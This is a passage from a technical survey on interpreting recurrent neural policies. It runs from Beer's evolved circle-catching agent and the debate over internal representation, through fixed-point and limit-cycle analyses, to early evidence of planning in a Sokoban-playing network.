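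The sum is the total influence on neuron i from all the neurons, including itself. For each neuron j, the bias θⱼ sets how easily it switches on and the gain gⱼ sets how sharply. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result into an output between 0 and 1. The weight wⱼᵢ sets how strongly that output excites neuron i, or inhibits it if the weight is negative. Iᵢ is the sensor input to neuron i, which is zero if the neuron has no sensor.

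A neuron without feedback only smooths its inputs, but feedback can let it store information. The steepest slope of σ is 1/4, so if the gain is 1, a neuron whose self-connection is stronger than 4 can have two stable resting states for the same input, as the one-unit network did. Two neurons that inhibit each other strongly enough can do the same.

### An agent that catches circles

Beer's agent has a round body, 30 units across, that slides left and right while objects fall towards it. Seven rays fan out above it, and each excites its own sensory neuron more strongly the closer an object is along that ray. The sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which feed two motor neurons. The difference between the motor neurons' outputs sets the agent's velocity. The left and right halves of the network mirror each other.

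The agent had to catch circles 30 units across and avoid diamonds with sides of 30 units, about 42.4 units from corner to corner. It scored higher the closer it finished to a circle and the further it finished from a diamond. Seven of fourteen evolutionary runs produced agents that averaged above 90 per cent. Beer analysed the best agent, which scored 99.83 per cent on the 24 trials used in evolution and 97.08 per cent on 10,000 trials with random starting positions.

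Many of the agent's mistakes with circles come from two ranges of starting position that lie between the positions tested during evolution. Some other mistakes are unavoidable. If a diamond starts exactly above the agent, the situation is symmetrical, so nothing can push the agent left rather than right, and it stays put and catches the diamond.

The agent first moves underneath the falling object, whatever its shape, and then scans back and forth. If the object is a circle, the swings shrink until it is centred. If it is a diamond, the agent begins to swing in much the same way, but pauses where it would have turned back a second time for a circle, and then moves away. Beer thinks the scanning accentuates a difference between the shapes that the agent's seven rays would barely detect if the agent stayed still.

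He also held objects at fixed heights. At a height of 75, the agent correctly centred circles and avoided diamonds, but at 50 it did the reverse. This reversal never matters in a normal trial, because by the time an object reaches that height, the agent has already centred the circle or moved away from the diamond.

### Width, and the timing of the decision

To find out which features of the shapes matter, Beer gave the agent objects with different combinations of corners. The circle fits inside the diamond, so the two shapes differ only at the corners, and the agent never sees the top corner. A corner on either side was enough to make it avoid the object, but the bottom corner hardly mattered. This suggested that the agent responds to width. Beer then varied the width of lines, wedges, ellipses and several other shapes. For all of them, the agent switched from catching to avoiding at a width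 of about 33.

In a modular summary, one part of the network measures the width, another compares it with 33, and a third steers. This summary predicts nearly every response in the original task, but it fails on new objects because catching becomes more common again at widths of around 40. It also doesn't explain the reversal at a height of 50.

The agent does not make its choice at a definite moment. Beer swapped the circle for a diamond, or the reverse, at different times during the fall. The effect of a swap comes and goes, whereas with a single moment of decision, only swaps before that moment would change the outcome. While the agent is first moving under a circle, a swap to a diamond still changes what it does. During the first scan, a swap mostly makes no difference. During later scans it matters again, except around the points where the agent reverses direction. Beer concludes that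 there is no stable decision until the agent has almost finished carrying it out.

### Three levels of explanation

Beer begins with the coupled system, whose sixteen variables are the states of the fourteen neurons and the object's height and horizontal position relative to the agent. The height always decreases, so this system has no resting points or limit cycles, and the agent distinguishes circles from diamonds entirely through transient behaviour.

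Sixteen dimensions cannot be drawn, so Beer chose three variables that gave a revealing view: the object's height, its horizontal position and the output of interneuron 9. The trajectories form two bundles, one for objects that start on each side, and the bundles wind around each other. When the object is a circle, the bundles cross three times and then merge at the midline, which produces a catch. As the object gets wider, the bundles unwind and no longer merge after the third crossing, so the agent avoids the object until, at a width of about 40, they start to merge at the third crossing instead.

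If this is right, even wider objects should make the bundles merge at the second crossing and then at the first, so catching should increase in two more ranges of width. Beer tested diamonds up to 100 units wide and found both ranges, one from about 48 to 54 and the other starting at around 59. Describing the agent as a width detector with a threshold would not have predicted them.

To explain what produces the bundles, Beer separated the agent from its environment and used the quasistatic approximation to map the velocity at which the agent would settle for each position of the object. The map has regions where the agent would move towards the object, regions where it would move away, and a central region where it would come to rest. Because the neurons respond with a delay, the agent overshoots the midline and turns back, which produces the scanning. When Beer made the interneurons faster,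 performance dropped sharply.

The map also shows why width matters. When an object of width w is directly above the agent, a ray of slope m meets its edge at a height of mw/2. An object 1.4 times as wide therefore starts to block the same ray at 1.4 times the height. The boundaries on the map follow these lines, so a wider object stretches the whole pattern upwards. With a diamond, the regions that push the agent away reach high enough to deflect it before it comes to rest. Beer used this geometry to predict, fairly accurately, where the extra peaks in catching begin.

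The map doesn't determine every outcome, since some trajectories enter the central region and leave it again. Beer compared a normal catch, a mistaken catch, a normal avoidance and a mistaken avoidance. In all four, the network was heading for a resting point at which the agent would stop moving. It reached that point in the two catches, but in the two avoidances the object left the region first. The outcome depended on the network's state when the object entered the region as well as on the object's path.

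The third level is the neurons. Four of the five interneurons account for most of the behaviour, in the mirrored pairs 8 and 12, and 9 and 11. When an object blocks the middle five rays or all seven, the sensory neurons inhibit these four more than they excite them. The four interneurons then become inactive, which creates the central region where the agent comes to rest. Interneuron 9 drives the left-to-right scans. During the last such scan before a catch, interneuron 12 becomes active early, inhibits interneuron 9 and pushes the motors the other way. Beer predicted that cutting the connection from 12 to 9 at this moment would make the agent overshoot. It did, and the agent went on to avoid the circle.

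These successes differ in kind, since the crossing bundles predicted how the agent would treat unfamiliar objects, while the wiring predicted the effect of damage. Beer says that going beyond a description of the coupled system requires taking it apart and studying how the parts interact, which fits Zednik's view of the model as mechanistic. But interneuron 12, for example, contributes to a catch only because of when it becomes active, so a list giving each part a fixed function would leave out much of how the agent works.

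### Does it contain a circle detector?

Beer found no circle or corner detector in the network. The interneurons are active at several points during both circle and diamond trials, and he saw no evidence that any combination of them represents the object's width. In his view, the agent's distinction between the shapes arises only as the network, the body and the falling object interact. He compares a correct response to juggling, which a mistimed throw can disrupt, and treats the agent's errors as a similar loss of coordination rather than as misrepresentations.

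Beer's case is convincing for individual neurons. It is weaker for combinations of neurons, because there are endlessly many and he reports no systematic search. Some information about width must be present at some stage, since the agent ends up acting differently depending on width, so the dispute can't be about whether the internal state correlates with width. Beer accepts that no single example could refute the idea of representation. But he worries that if "representation" comes to mean only a correlated internal state, the claim that minds work by representation is no longer testable.

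Beer had raised the question of detectors in 1996, before he analysed this agent. Fitzpatrick took up the question at MIT in *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, evolving his own agent with the same body, task and network design. Fitzpatrick's agent also relied on width, treating a circle 42.4 units wide as a diamond and a diamond 30 units wide as a circle.

Fitzpatrick next made one sensor respond as if the object had the opposite shape while the other six responded normally, which would be almost impossible in an animal. He did this because blinding a sensor also disturbed the agent's approach and steering, which made the results hard to interpret. Only two of the seven sensors had much influence on the choice. There was a gap between the periods when these two were active for a circle, but the periods overlapped for a diamond. By artificially changing the length of this gap, Fitzpatrick could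 move the agent's behaviour all the way from approach to avoidance. The agent also made the same choices when each sensor registered only whether an object was present, not how far away it was.

The pattern was harder to see inside the network because the activity of every interneuron correlated with the object's width, as might be expected when every sensory neuron connects to every interneuron. So Fitzpatrick gave each interneuron a "kick", a small sudden change in its activity, at different times. Three of the five interneurons were insensitive to kicks throughout. A kick to either of the other two could make the agent treat the object as the opposite shape, but only between roughly steps 50 and 100 of the simulation.

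Fitzpatrick decided against calling this a representation because the same neurons have a different significance earlier and later, and because a different pair takes over when the object falls on the other side. The second reason is weak, since he had imposed mirror symmetry on the network, which guaranteed the switch. The first is better, but a computer also reuses a memory location for different purposes. By Bechtel's test, the state of those two neurons during the sensitive period arguably represents width, because it carries that information and the rest of the network acts on it.

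The kicks identified a time and a place at which an experimenter could change the outcome. Fitzpatrick's agent ignored a change of shape after a limited period, while Beer's stayed sensitive to one until late in the object's fall. Fitzpatrick mentions in a footnote that another agent he evolved did have a neuron that went high for diamonds and low for circles. So one cannot tell from the task or the network's layout whether evolution will produce something like a detector.

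### Judgement, action and the right level of description

Andy Clark admired the analysis but doubted that it would extend to more sophisticated agents. In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, he imagines a child playing the same task as a video game. She may make a move and know at once that it is wrong, but be unable to correct it. Beer's agent can't be in this position, because the same few neurons handle both judgement and action, and its movements are the only evidence of what it has judged.

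Clark also questions Beer's conclusion about timing, which treats a decision as an irreversible commitment. People often make a firm decision and later change their minds, and it seems odd to say that they hadn't decided the first time. More broadly, he worries that putting neurons, body and environment into the same equations may hide the difference between things that affect an agent's behaviour by changing what it believes and things that affect it in other ways. He suspects that an agent that really knew the difference between circles and diamonds would have internal states that code for it.

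None of this shows that Beer's agent has a hidden representation, and Clark admits that he may seem to be changing his criteria. But he has identified something the task can't test. An experiment could test it by evolving a network with an extra output that reports the object's shape and has no effect on movement. If the report was sometimes right when the movement was wrong, there would be a reason to distinguish what the network registers from what it does.

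In *Mind/body problems?*, de Pinedo and Noble argue that Beer should have been more radical. They agree that the agent has no internal representations, but they think he wrongly assumes that we must either explain knowledge by internal representations or drop the notion of knowledge altogether. They keep the notions of knowledge and meaning but attribute them to the agent and environment together.

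They also point out that Beer has to describe the agent as a circle catcher and diamond avoider, and argue that it would be extremely hard to see what all the complexity was for from the differential equations alone. Beer's plots support this argument, because he shades each trajectory of the coupled system by how well the agent caught the object, which makes the two outcomes easy to tell apart. But the label describes what evolution rewarded, so it is reliable only for the conditions under which the agent evolved. It is wrong for a 50-unit diamond, or for a circle held close to the agent.

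### Comparing an object with one that has gone

Beer conceded that his task may not be "representation-hungry" in Clark and Toribio's sense, because the object is always in view. In 2015 he and Paul Williams published an analysis of agents whose task requires memory. An agent first stays still and watches one object fall. A second object then falls, and the agent must catch it if it is smaller than the first and avoid it otherwise.

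The correct response to a given second object depends on the size of the first, which is no longer there, so a successful agent must carry some trace of that size. In a talk abstract about the work, Beer reports that evolution produced both largely disembodied strategies and strongly embodied ones. In principle, the trace could be in the network, or an agent free to move while the first object falls could keep it in the position of its body.

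Beer and Williams analysed the same agent in two ways. The first used information theory, particularly mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the first object has four equally likely sizes, so identifying its size takes two bits. A neuron that is active after the two larger sizes and inactive after the two smaller ones provides one bit about the size, while a neuron that is equally active after all four provides none.

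Beer and Williams calculated how much each neuron's state revealed about the first object's size at each moment. This let them trace the information through the network and find which neurons still carried it at the end of the first stage. For the second stage, they measured how much a neuron's state revealed about which object was larger. In one neuron, this peaked at about the time when the trajectories leading to a catch differed most from those leading to avoidance.

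In the dynamical analysis, the network heads for the same attractor on every trial early in the second object's fall. As the object gets closer, the changing sensory input causes a bifurcation, after which there are two attractors. The trajectories split into two groups, each heading for a different attractor, and the agent either catches the object or avoids it.

Calculating mutual information requires comparing many trials. On a single trial a neuron has one level of activity at each moment, and that level carries information only because it would have been different after a different object. A trajectory describes one trial from beginning to end. An interpreter can therefore use the informational analysis to find where and when information about the first object's size is available, but needs the dynamical analysis to see what pushes the agent towards one response. The dynamical analysis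 does not identify which neuron kept track of the size.

Neither measurement alone shows that the agent uses the information in a particular neuron. To test this, an experimenter could set the neuron to the level it normally has after a larger first object and check whether the agent now compares the second object with that larger size. If it did, the neuron would be standing in for the absent first object and guiding behaviour. The circle-catching agent didn't need such a stand-in, so Beer's negative finding about circle detectors shouldn't be generalised to tasks that need memory.

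### How much a few small agents can establish

One agent is enough to show that a task can be done without a dedicated detector. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, argue that Beer's models expose misconceptions about behaviours that people had expected to involve internal representations, and also provide genuine dynamical explanations. But a single agent can't show how common its solution is. Beer studied the best one he had, and says no one had yet compared many successful agents on this task, although he and his colleagues had done so for evolved walking circuits. The differences between his agent and Fitzpatrick's suggest that such a comparison would find several kinds of solution.

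The researchers also chose the tasks by hand, and some choices had effects they may not have intended. Beer had speculated that his agents would tell smooth objects from pointed ones, but he made the diamonds wider than the circles, so width was an easier cue. When Fitzpatrick gave the two shapes the same width, his best agent was not very robust. He adds that the simulation has no noise, and that noise can change a system's dynamics considerably. Each of these agents also had only one task. Later sections describe an agent evolved for two tasks and agents that relearn which smell predicts food.

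Size is the most serious obstacle to applying the method to larger policies. Even with fourteen neurons, Beer had to search for a useful three-dimensional view. He could map resting velocities because the object's position relative to the agent has only two coordinates. With 100 values for each coordinate, there are 10,000 positions to check, whereas an environment with ten such variables would have 10²⁰ combinations.

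## Recurrent policies analysed together with their environments

Beer could map his agent's behaviour for every position of one falling object, but nobody can do this for a network of hundreds of units in a complicated environment. An interpreter can still search for the few states that shape how the network moves through the others. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a method for this that became common. They looked for a trained network's fixed points (another name for resting points) and studied how the state moves near each one.

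### Finding fixed points

Let F(x) be the velocity of the network's state x while its input stays constant. At a fixed point, F(x) = 0. Running the network forward finds attractors, and running it backward finds points that repel in every direction. Neither finds a saddle, which attracts along some directions and repels along others. Sussillo and Barak therefore defined

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²,

which is half the squared speed, and had an optimiser adjust x to make q as small as possible. The optimiser doesn't follow the path that the network would take, so it can stop at a saddle. Sussillo and Barak ran it many times, starting from states that the network visits during its task. This concentrates the search on the relevant region but doesn't guarantee that it finds every fixed point.

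Sometimes q has a minimum that is small but not zero. The one-unit network from the first section has one when its input is −0.6. The upper attractor no longer exists, but near 0.74 the state moves by only about 0.034 per step. Sussillo and Barak analyse these slow points in the same way as fixed points, because a memory only has to last as long as the task.

Close to a fixed point, the motion is nearly linear. A small displacement d from the point changes at the rate Jd, where the Jacobian matrix J describes how a small change in each unit affects every unit's velocity. Displacements in the direction associated with an eigenvalue of J shrink if the eigenvalue's real part is negative and grow if it is positive. A pair of complex eigenvalues means that the state spirals, and their imaginary part gives the speed of rotation.

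Sussillo and Barak's main example is a network of 1,000 units that stores three bits. Each of three inputs occasionally delivers a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output has to hold the sign of the latest pulse. Their search found 26 fixed points. Eight are attractors, one for each combination of bits, and sixteen are saddles with one unstable direction. To see whether the network uses these saddles, they gradually increased the size of a pulse meant to flip one bit. Larger pulses brought the state closer to a saddle, until one was large enough to move it across to the other attractor. The remaining two fixed points have four unstable directions each and no obvious purpose.

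A modular design made of three separate copies of the one-unit memory would have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 fixed points: 8 attractors, 12 saddles with one unstable direction, 6 with two, and 1 with three. The trained network has the same eight attractors but different saddles, and three one-unit memories could never produce the four unstable directions found in it. So the network does the same job as three independent memories but isn't made of them. Its responses to full-sized pulses wouldn't show this difference, though its responses to weak or overlapping pulses might.

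Another network, with 200 units, had to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, set by a constant input. For each input, Sussillo and Barak found a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, where the linearized dynamics had one unstable pair of complex eigenvalues. The imaginary part of these eigenvalues closely matched the required frequency, even though the network's state stays far from the fixed point. Each fixed point exists only while its input is present.

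### When actions change the input

In Sussillo and Barak's tasks, the experimenter chooses the inputs, so it makes sense to hold them constant. But a policy's actions affect its inputs. Suppose a robot is facing a wall. If an interpreter freezes the camera image, the network may settle at a fixed point that turns the robot left. When the robot is free to move, turning changes the image, perhaps long before the network settles, so the network may never get near that fixed point.

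A more serious problem is that the network can be perfectly stable while the loop is not. Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, study a task simple enough to show this exactly. A network has to push a mass to a target and keep it there, but it observes only the mass's position p, measured from the target, and not its velocity v. At each step

p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t)
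v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t),

where u is the network's push. Early in training, the network learns to push against the displacement, so that u = −gp for some small positive number g. It barely uses its recurrent connections at this stage. If we ignore them altogether, any disturbance to the hidden state vanishes in one step, and the network by itself could hardly be more stable.

But the eigenvalues of the loop are 1 ± i√g, which have magnitude √(1 + g). In a system that moves in steps, a disturbance shrinks only if the eigenvalues have magnitude less than 1. With g = 0.1, the mass swings back and forth across the target, and the swings grow by about 5 per cent per step, or roughly elevenfold over the 50 steps of a training episode. Making g smaller slows this growth but can't stop it.

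The remedy is to respond to velocity as well. If u = −k₁p − k₂v, the swings can die away only if k₂ > k₁ > 0. Since the network can't observe velocity, it has to estimate it from changes in position, which requires memory. This is a modest case of the internal stand-ins that Clark and Toribio discussed, because the velocity is present in the world and missing only from the current observation.

Ger and Barak also tested whether learning from recorded responses can replace learning in the loop. They took two identical networks of 100 units and trained one by letting it control the mass. The other received random positions and learned to copy the responses of a network that had already mastered the task. As its copying improved, its ability to control the mass first got better, then collapsed, and eventually recovered with only a minor further improvement in copying. Two versions of a network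 can therefore copy almost equally well even though only one of them can control the mass. Positions from successful control might have been better training material than random ones, but they would still omit the situations that only a worse controller gets into.

Many policies also receive their own previous action as an input. Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, compare ways of encoding this action and find that the choice can greatly affect how well an agent learns. One option adds a term for the action to the memory update. Another multiplies the action with the other inputs, which in effect gives each action its own set of weights. To find the fixed points of such a network, an interpreter also has to hold the action constant, and the network may have different attractors for turning left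 and turning right.

### Learning in a closed loop

The loop's eigenvalues also explain the course of training. Ger and Barak simplified the network by removing its nonlinearity, fixing its input weights and restricting its recurrent weight matrix to the product of two vectors. This let them replace the hundred hidden units with two summary variables and still describe the mass's motion exactly. Adding the mass's position and velocity gives a system of four variables.

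Performance improves rapidly at first, as the network learns to push against the displacement. At the end of this stage, the loop has a pair of complex eigenvalues with magnitude greater than 1, so the oscillations grow. Performance then hardly improves during a long plateau, while the recurrent weights change and the network acquires the memory it needs to infer velocity. The plateau ends when the magnitudes of the two eigenvalues fall below 1 and the oscillations die away. In the last stage, the network learns to bring the mass to the target quickly and without oscillating.

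The recurrent weights alone aren't enough to locate the end of the plateau, because the loop's stability also depends on the mass. Likewise, the friction a steam governor needed for stability depended on the engine and its load. Ger and Barak claim that tracking the eigenvalues of the coupled system is necessary and sufficient to uncover how learning unfolds, which is convincing for their linear model. In a richer task, where a network had to move a cursor along a path composed of several frequencies, the eigenvalues of the recurrent weights alone also changed as the network learned each new frequency. So the network's own eigenvalues can be informative, even though they don't determine whether the loop is stable.

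Their explanation for the plateau is that training has two aims that conflict. A strong push reduces the error over the next few steps, but without an estimate of velocity it makes the later swings worse. If this is right, the length of the training episodes should matter, because a short episode ends before the swings have grown much. Ger and Barak started several networks from the same weights and varied the episode length. As predicted, short episodes pushed the leading eigenvalue away from stability and long ones pulled it towards stability. A policy can therefore do fairly well on every training episode and still fail if someone leaves it running for longer. (The safety checks that a later section describes also follow the whole loop, for much the same reason.)

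The mathematics assumes a linear network and environment, and Ger and Barak calculated the gradient directly instead of estimating it from trial and error. They leave open how far the results extend to rewards that arrive rarely.

### Cycles in mazes and games

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to policies that have to explore. In one set of tasks, an agent navigates a randomly generated 10 × 10 grid maze, seeing only the 3 × 3 area around it. The other tasks come from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels, in which the agent sees the screen as a colour image.

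Li and colleagues also varied the training method and the architecture. They trained some policies with PPO, a widely used gradient-based method, and others with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and favour those that score well. The networks were plain recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba models. A GRU has gates that control how much of its memory it overwrites at each step, and Mamba is a more recent design for processing sequences.

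In every case the agent plays the same maze or level several times in a row. When the agent reaches the goal, the environment returns it to the start, but its hidden state carries over. The agent can therefore search during the first few episodes and then use what it has learned, without any change to its weights. After a few episodes, a successful agent follows the same route each time. Li and colleagues found that the hidden state then traces a closed loop, returning to within about 10⁻⁵ of where it was one episode earlier.

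They describe this as a limit cycle of the joint system, whose state is the pair (s, h) of environment state and hidden state. The system is hybrid, meaning it combines ordinary updates with sudden jumps, because reaching the goal triggers a reset that changes s but not h.

A limit cycle has to attract nearby trajectories, so Li and colleagues measured what happens to small disturbances. They ran each policy twice, with a tiny difference between the two starting states, and tracked the distance δ between the runs. Their finite-time Lyapunov indicator is the average over K steps of the logarithm of the growth in δ. The distances in between cancel, so for large K it is very nearly

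λ = (1/K) log(δ(t+K)/δ(t)).

A negative λ means that the two runs converge, a positive λ that they separate exponentially, and a λ near zero that the gap persists. In the one-unit network, λ would be about −1.8 near the attractor at 0.958 and about 0.69 near the unstable point at 0. Using K = 1,000, Li and colleagues found that λ clustered below zero for trained policies and was positive for networks with random weights. The trained policies were GRUs trained with evolution strategies on mazes, and GRUs and Mamba models trained with PPO on a game called Jumper.

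Convergence is not the defining signature of limit cycles, although the paper calls it that. The indicator is also negative for a resting point, and it is zero for a cycle whose timing isn't set from outside, because nothing corrects a disturbance that moves the system ahead or behind. If someone briefly opens a window in the thermostat's room, for example, every later switch of the heater happens at a shifted time. The hidden state's return to the same place is the evidence that it cycles, and the indicator shows that this motion is stable.

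The negative value also suggests that the timing comes from the agent's interaction with the maze. With four possible moves, a tiny disturbance to the hidden state will rarely change which move scores highest. If the agent takes that move, it visits the same squares at the same times and receives the same observations, which return the hidden state to its undisturbed trajectory.

### The periodic drive

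Li and colleagues give a similar explanation. Once the agent repeats its route, its observations repeat too, so the network receives a periodic input, which they call a periodically kicked drive. Suppose also that the network is contractive, meaning that under the same input, the gap between any two hidden states shrinks by at least some fixed factor at each step. If the gap shrinks by 10 per cent per step, a 50-step episode reduces it to about half a per cent of its original size. As the episode repeats, all starting states converge to a single trajectory that repeats with the input. Li and colleagues prove this for any region of state space in which the network is contractive and which the hidden state never leaves.

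The proof treats the observations as given, but in a real run the agent's actions produce them. Li and colleagues therefore checked whether a cycle can sustain itself. They recorded the observations and actions from one settled episode of a trained agent. Then they started the network from 100,000 random hidden states, replayed the observations in a loop for 1,000 steps, and kept the runs in which the hidden state had settled into a cycle. For those runs, they checked whether the network would have chosen the recorded action at every step.

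Most of the cycles couldn't occur in a real run. Li and colleagues call these "ghost orbits". They are stable when the recorded inputs are replayed, but the live network would at some step choose a different action, and its observations would then differ from the recording. Someone who only replayed inputs would have identified many attractors that play no part in the agent's behaviour.

The ghost orbits also show that the network isn't contractive everywhere. If it were, the same input would bring every starting state to the same cycle. Where the network ends up depends on its starting state, as in the one-unit network with two attractors.

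Li and colleagues found self-sustaining cycles only in trained networks, and they take this as evidence that the cycles aren't an artefact of the resets. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a network must reproduce the actions of a successful episode to pass the check, and one with random weights is unlikely to do that whatever its dynamics. Once a trained agent has settled into a repeating route, its own hidden state follows a cycle that passes.

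### How much of the cycle is built into the task

Every episode has the same maze, start and goal, and the training rewards efficient routes. An agent that has found a good route is likely to take it again, so the cycle in its position follows from the task. The appearance of these cycles across architectures and training methods is less surprising than Li and colleagues suggest, since their explanation requires only a repeated input and a network in which small disturbances die out.

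By comparison, the joint system of Beer's circle-catching agent and its environment has no limit cycle, because the object always falls. If someone dropped the same circle again each time it landed and returned the agent to its starting position without resetting its neurons, the joint system would probably settle into a cycle. But the agent would still catch circles in the same way, and all the interesting dynamics would still be in the transient movement within each fall.

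The hidden state isn't guaranteed to cycle. A network could have kept a running count of the episodes, so that its hidden state never returned to the same place, or it could have let small errors build up from one episode to the next. Li and colleagues found that the policies they studied generally do neither, which helps explain why these policies behave consistently once they have adapted. This finding doesn't explain how the policies first find the goal, because that search ends before the cycle begins. Li and colleagues leave the search to future work.

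Two of the games, Bossfight and Bigfish, come closer to testing the claim without exact repetition. Their enemies, projectiles or fish move in ways the agent doesn't fully control, so it has to keep reacting to new situations. After a disturbance to the hidden state, these policies could take much longer to approach a stable pattern, and some levels showed only partial recovery, as one would expect if repeated input contributes much to the stability. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only episodic tasks, and say that policies in continuing tasks might have fixed points or chaotic attractors instead. A useful intermediate experiment would keep the maze the same but choose a new starting square for each episode.

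### Reading and implanting a route

Different routes correspond to different cycles, and Li and colleagues asked whether similar routes have similar cycles. They turned each route into an image that is brightest along the path and fades with distance from it, so that the difference between two images measures how far apart the routes are. They summarised each cycle by its centre, the average of its hidden states. They then compared the images with the centres using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the pair of directions, one in each set of data, along which the two sets correlate most strongly, and then finds further pairs.

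The correlations stayed above 0.7 for all ten pairs of directions examined. Distances between cycles also correlated with distances between routes, at 0.95 for Mamba policies in mazes and 0.75 for GRU policies in Jumper.

As a control, Li and colleagues generated random hidden states and adjusted them to produce the same actions as a trained agent. With these states, the correlations collapsed after the third pair, which rules out that the match comes merely from choosing the right actions. But the random states did not depend on what the agent saw. The observations along a route carry a lot of information about the route, and even an untrained network may preserve some of it. Feeding the same observations to an untrained recurrent network would be a stronger control.

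Li and colleagues provide more persuasive evidence by intervening on GRU policies in mazes. An agent that starts a maze with a blank memory typically needs about 250 steps to settle on a good route. When they started it with the hidden state from an already settled cycle, it needed about 50. It still needed about 50 when they kept only the directions of that state that correlated most strongly with the route and randomised the others. When they randomised only those directions, it needed about 250 again.

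So the hidden state appears to contain information about the route, and the agent uses it. This is a representation by Bechtel's test, since the whole route is not in view and the policy acts on the stored state. The result also fits a modular description better than one might expect from a paper about limit cycles, because a limited set of directions has an identifiable function, although these directions needn't line up with individual units. It would be even more convincing to implant the state for a longer route in the same maze and check whether the agent takes that route. Without this test, part of the implanted state may just be stopping the agent from exploring.

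### Whether one network stands for others

These analyses take a lot of work, so it matters whether an explanation of one network applies to others that learned the same task. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, including the three-bit memory and the sine wave. The networks varied in architecture, size, activation function, strength of the penalty on large weights, and random seed.

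Maheswaranathan and colleagues used canonical correlations to test whether two networks have the same arrangement of hidden states, up to a linear transformation. By this measure, networks grouped by architecture, and a trained network could even be more similar to an untrained one of the same architecture than to a trained one of a different kind. This is also a reason for caution about Li and colleagues' correlations, although they compare hidden states with routes rather than with another network, because a high canonical correlation does not by itself indicate a shared mechanism.

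The networks agreed much more closely in how their fixed points connect. For the three-bit memory, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started the state slightly away from each fixed point 100 times and recorded which fixed point it reached. The resulting diagrams of possible transitions were very similar across architectures. They left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points, less than 10 per cent of the total, so the agreement is slightly weaker than it appears. Still, someone who had worked out one of these networks would have understood the basic mechanism of most of them.

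Agreement of this kind depends on the task. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports several tasks on which networks with identical settings developed qualitatively different solutions, though these fell into a handful of classes. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) finds that networks with the same task and training objective can develop different internal structures. One feature, the relative independence of the units that generate the theta rhythm, mostly persisted across training runs. The paper concludes that researchers need several independent runs to tell a robust mechanism from one that arose by chance in a single run.

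Even when every network finds the same solution, the task may not require it. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, first trained a reference network in the normal way. They then trained another network on the same task with an added penalty, which was larger the better its activity could predict the reference network's activity. (The penalty ignored the part of the activity that directly determines the output, since the two networks need to agree on that.)

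Qian and Pehlevan trained forty networks normally on the three-bit memory task, and the activity of any one of them could predict the activity of any other almost perfectly. The reference network had the usual cube of eight attractors. The penalised network had no attractor for any of the eight memories and relied on oscillating activity instead. It still did the task, though its output was slightly less accurate. In another task, which required remembering an angle during a delay, normally trained networks held the angle in a ring of fixed points, while the penalised network kept it in a pattern that rotated throughout the delay.

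The two kinds of network also behave differently in unfamiliar conditions. Normally trained networks usually did better under their training conditions, but the penalised network clearly outperformed them when the angle task combined heavy noise with a long delay. It did clearly worse when the delay was short. The familiar attractors therefore reflect the training method's bias toward simple solutions as well as the demands of the task. Qian and Pehlevan studied one task at a time. A later section covers networks that learn many tasks, which also tend to reuse the same dynamical patterns.

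None of these populations consisted of policies acting in an environment. Li and colleagues, however, compared different architectures on the same Procgen level, and the cycles looked notably similar, possibly because the agents took similar routes and so received similar observations. Beer's and Fitzpatrick's agents had the same body and the same task, yet one stayed sensitive to a change of shape until late in the fall and the other did not. Similar cycles on one level are therefore weak evidence that two policies would search an unfamiliar level in the same way.

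## A planning procedure read from a network's weights

Li and colleagues did not explain how their maze policies find a route. The most detailed account of how a learned policy finds one comes from work on the puzzle game Sokoban, where researchers have traced much of the procedure to the network's weights.

### The game and the network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one push can make a level unsolvable. The levels here have four boxes, four targets and an 8 × 8 playing area inside a border of walls. The player loses 0.1 points per step. Putting a box on a target earns 1 point, taking it off loses 1, and finishing the level earns 10.

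Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the network's design in 2019. Training is model-free, meaning the network learns from reward alone and is not given a model of the game's rules or a search procedure.

The network has three layers with 32 channels each. Each channel is a map that holds one number for every square of the board, so the hidden state consists of 96 maps. Small grids of weights called kernels update these maps. A 3 × 3 kernel calculates a square's new value from the old values on that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and a final small network then chooses up, down, left or right. This design ties each number to a place on the board, but it doesn't specify what any channel should represent.

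### Signs of a plan

The first evidence of planning was that the network does better with more time. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, showed a trained network the opening position for six extra steps before letting it move. This raised the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved from 76.6 to 81.3 per cent. On levels that it could solve only with the extra time, it placed its first box about four steps too early without it.

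Near the start of a level, the agent often walks in a small loop without touching a box, although every step lowers its score. The loop gives the network extra time to compute, because the environment returns to its earlier state while the hidden state continues to change. Forcing the network to take six thinking steps removed about three-quarters of these early loops. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then made the same moves as it had after the loop for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels.

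To find out what changes, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activity. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. (Either prediction could also be "never".) Probes trained on the hidden state did far better than probes trained on the board itself. When drawn as arrows, the hidden-state probes' predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes matched the agent's later moves more closely as the network computed for longer.

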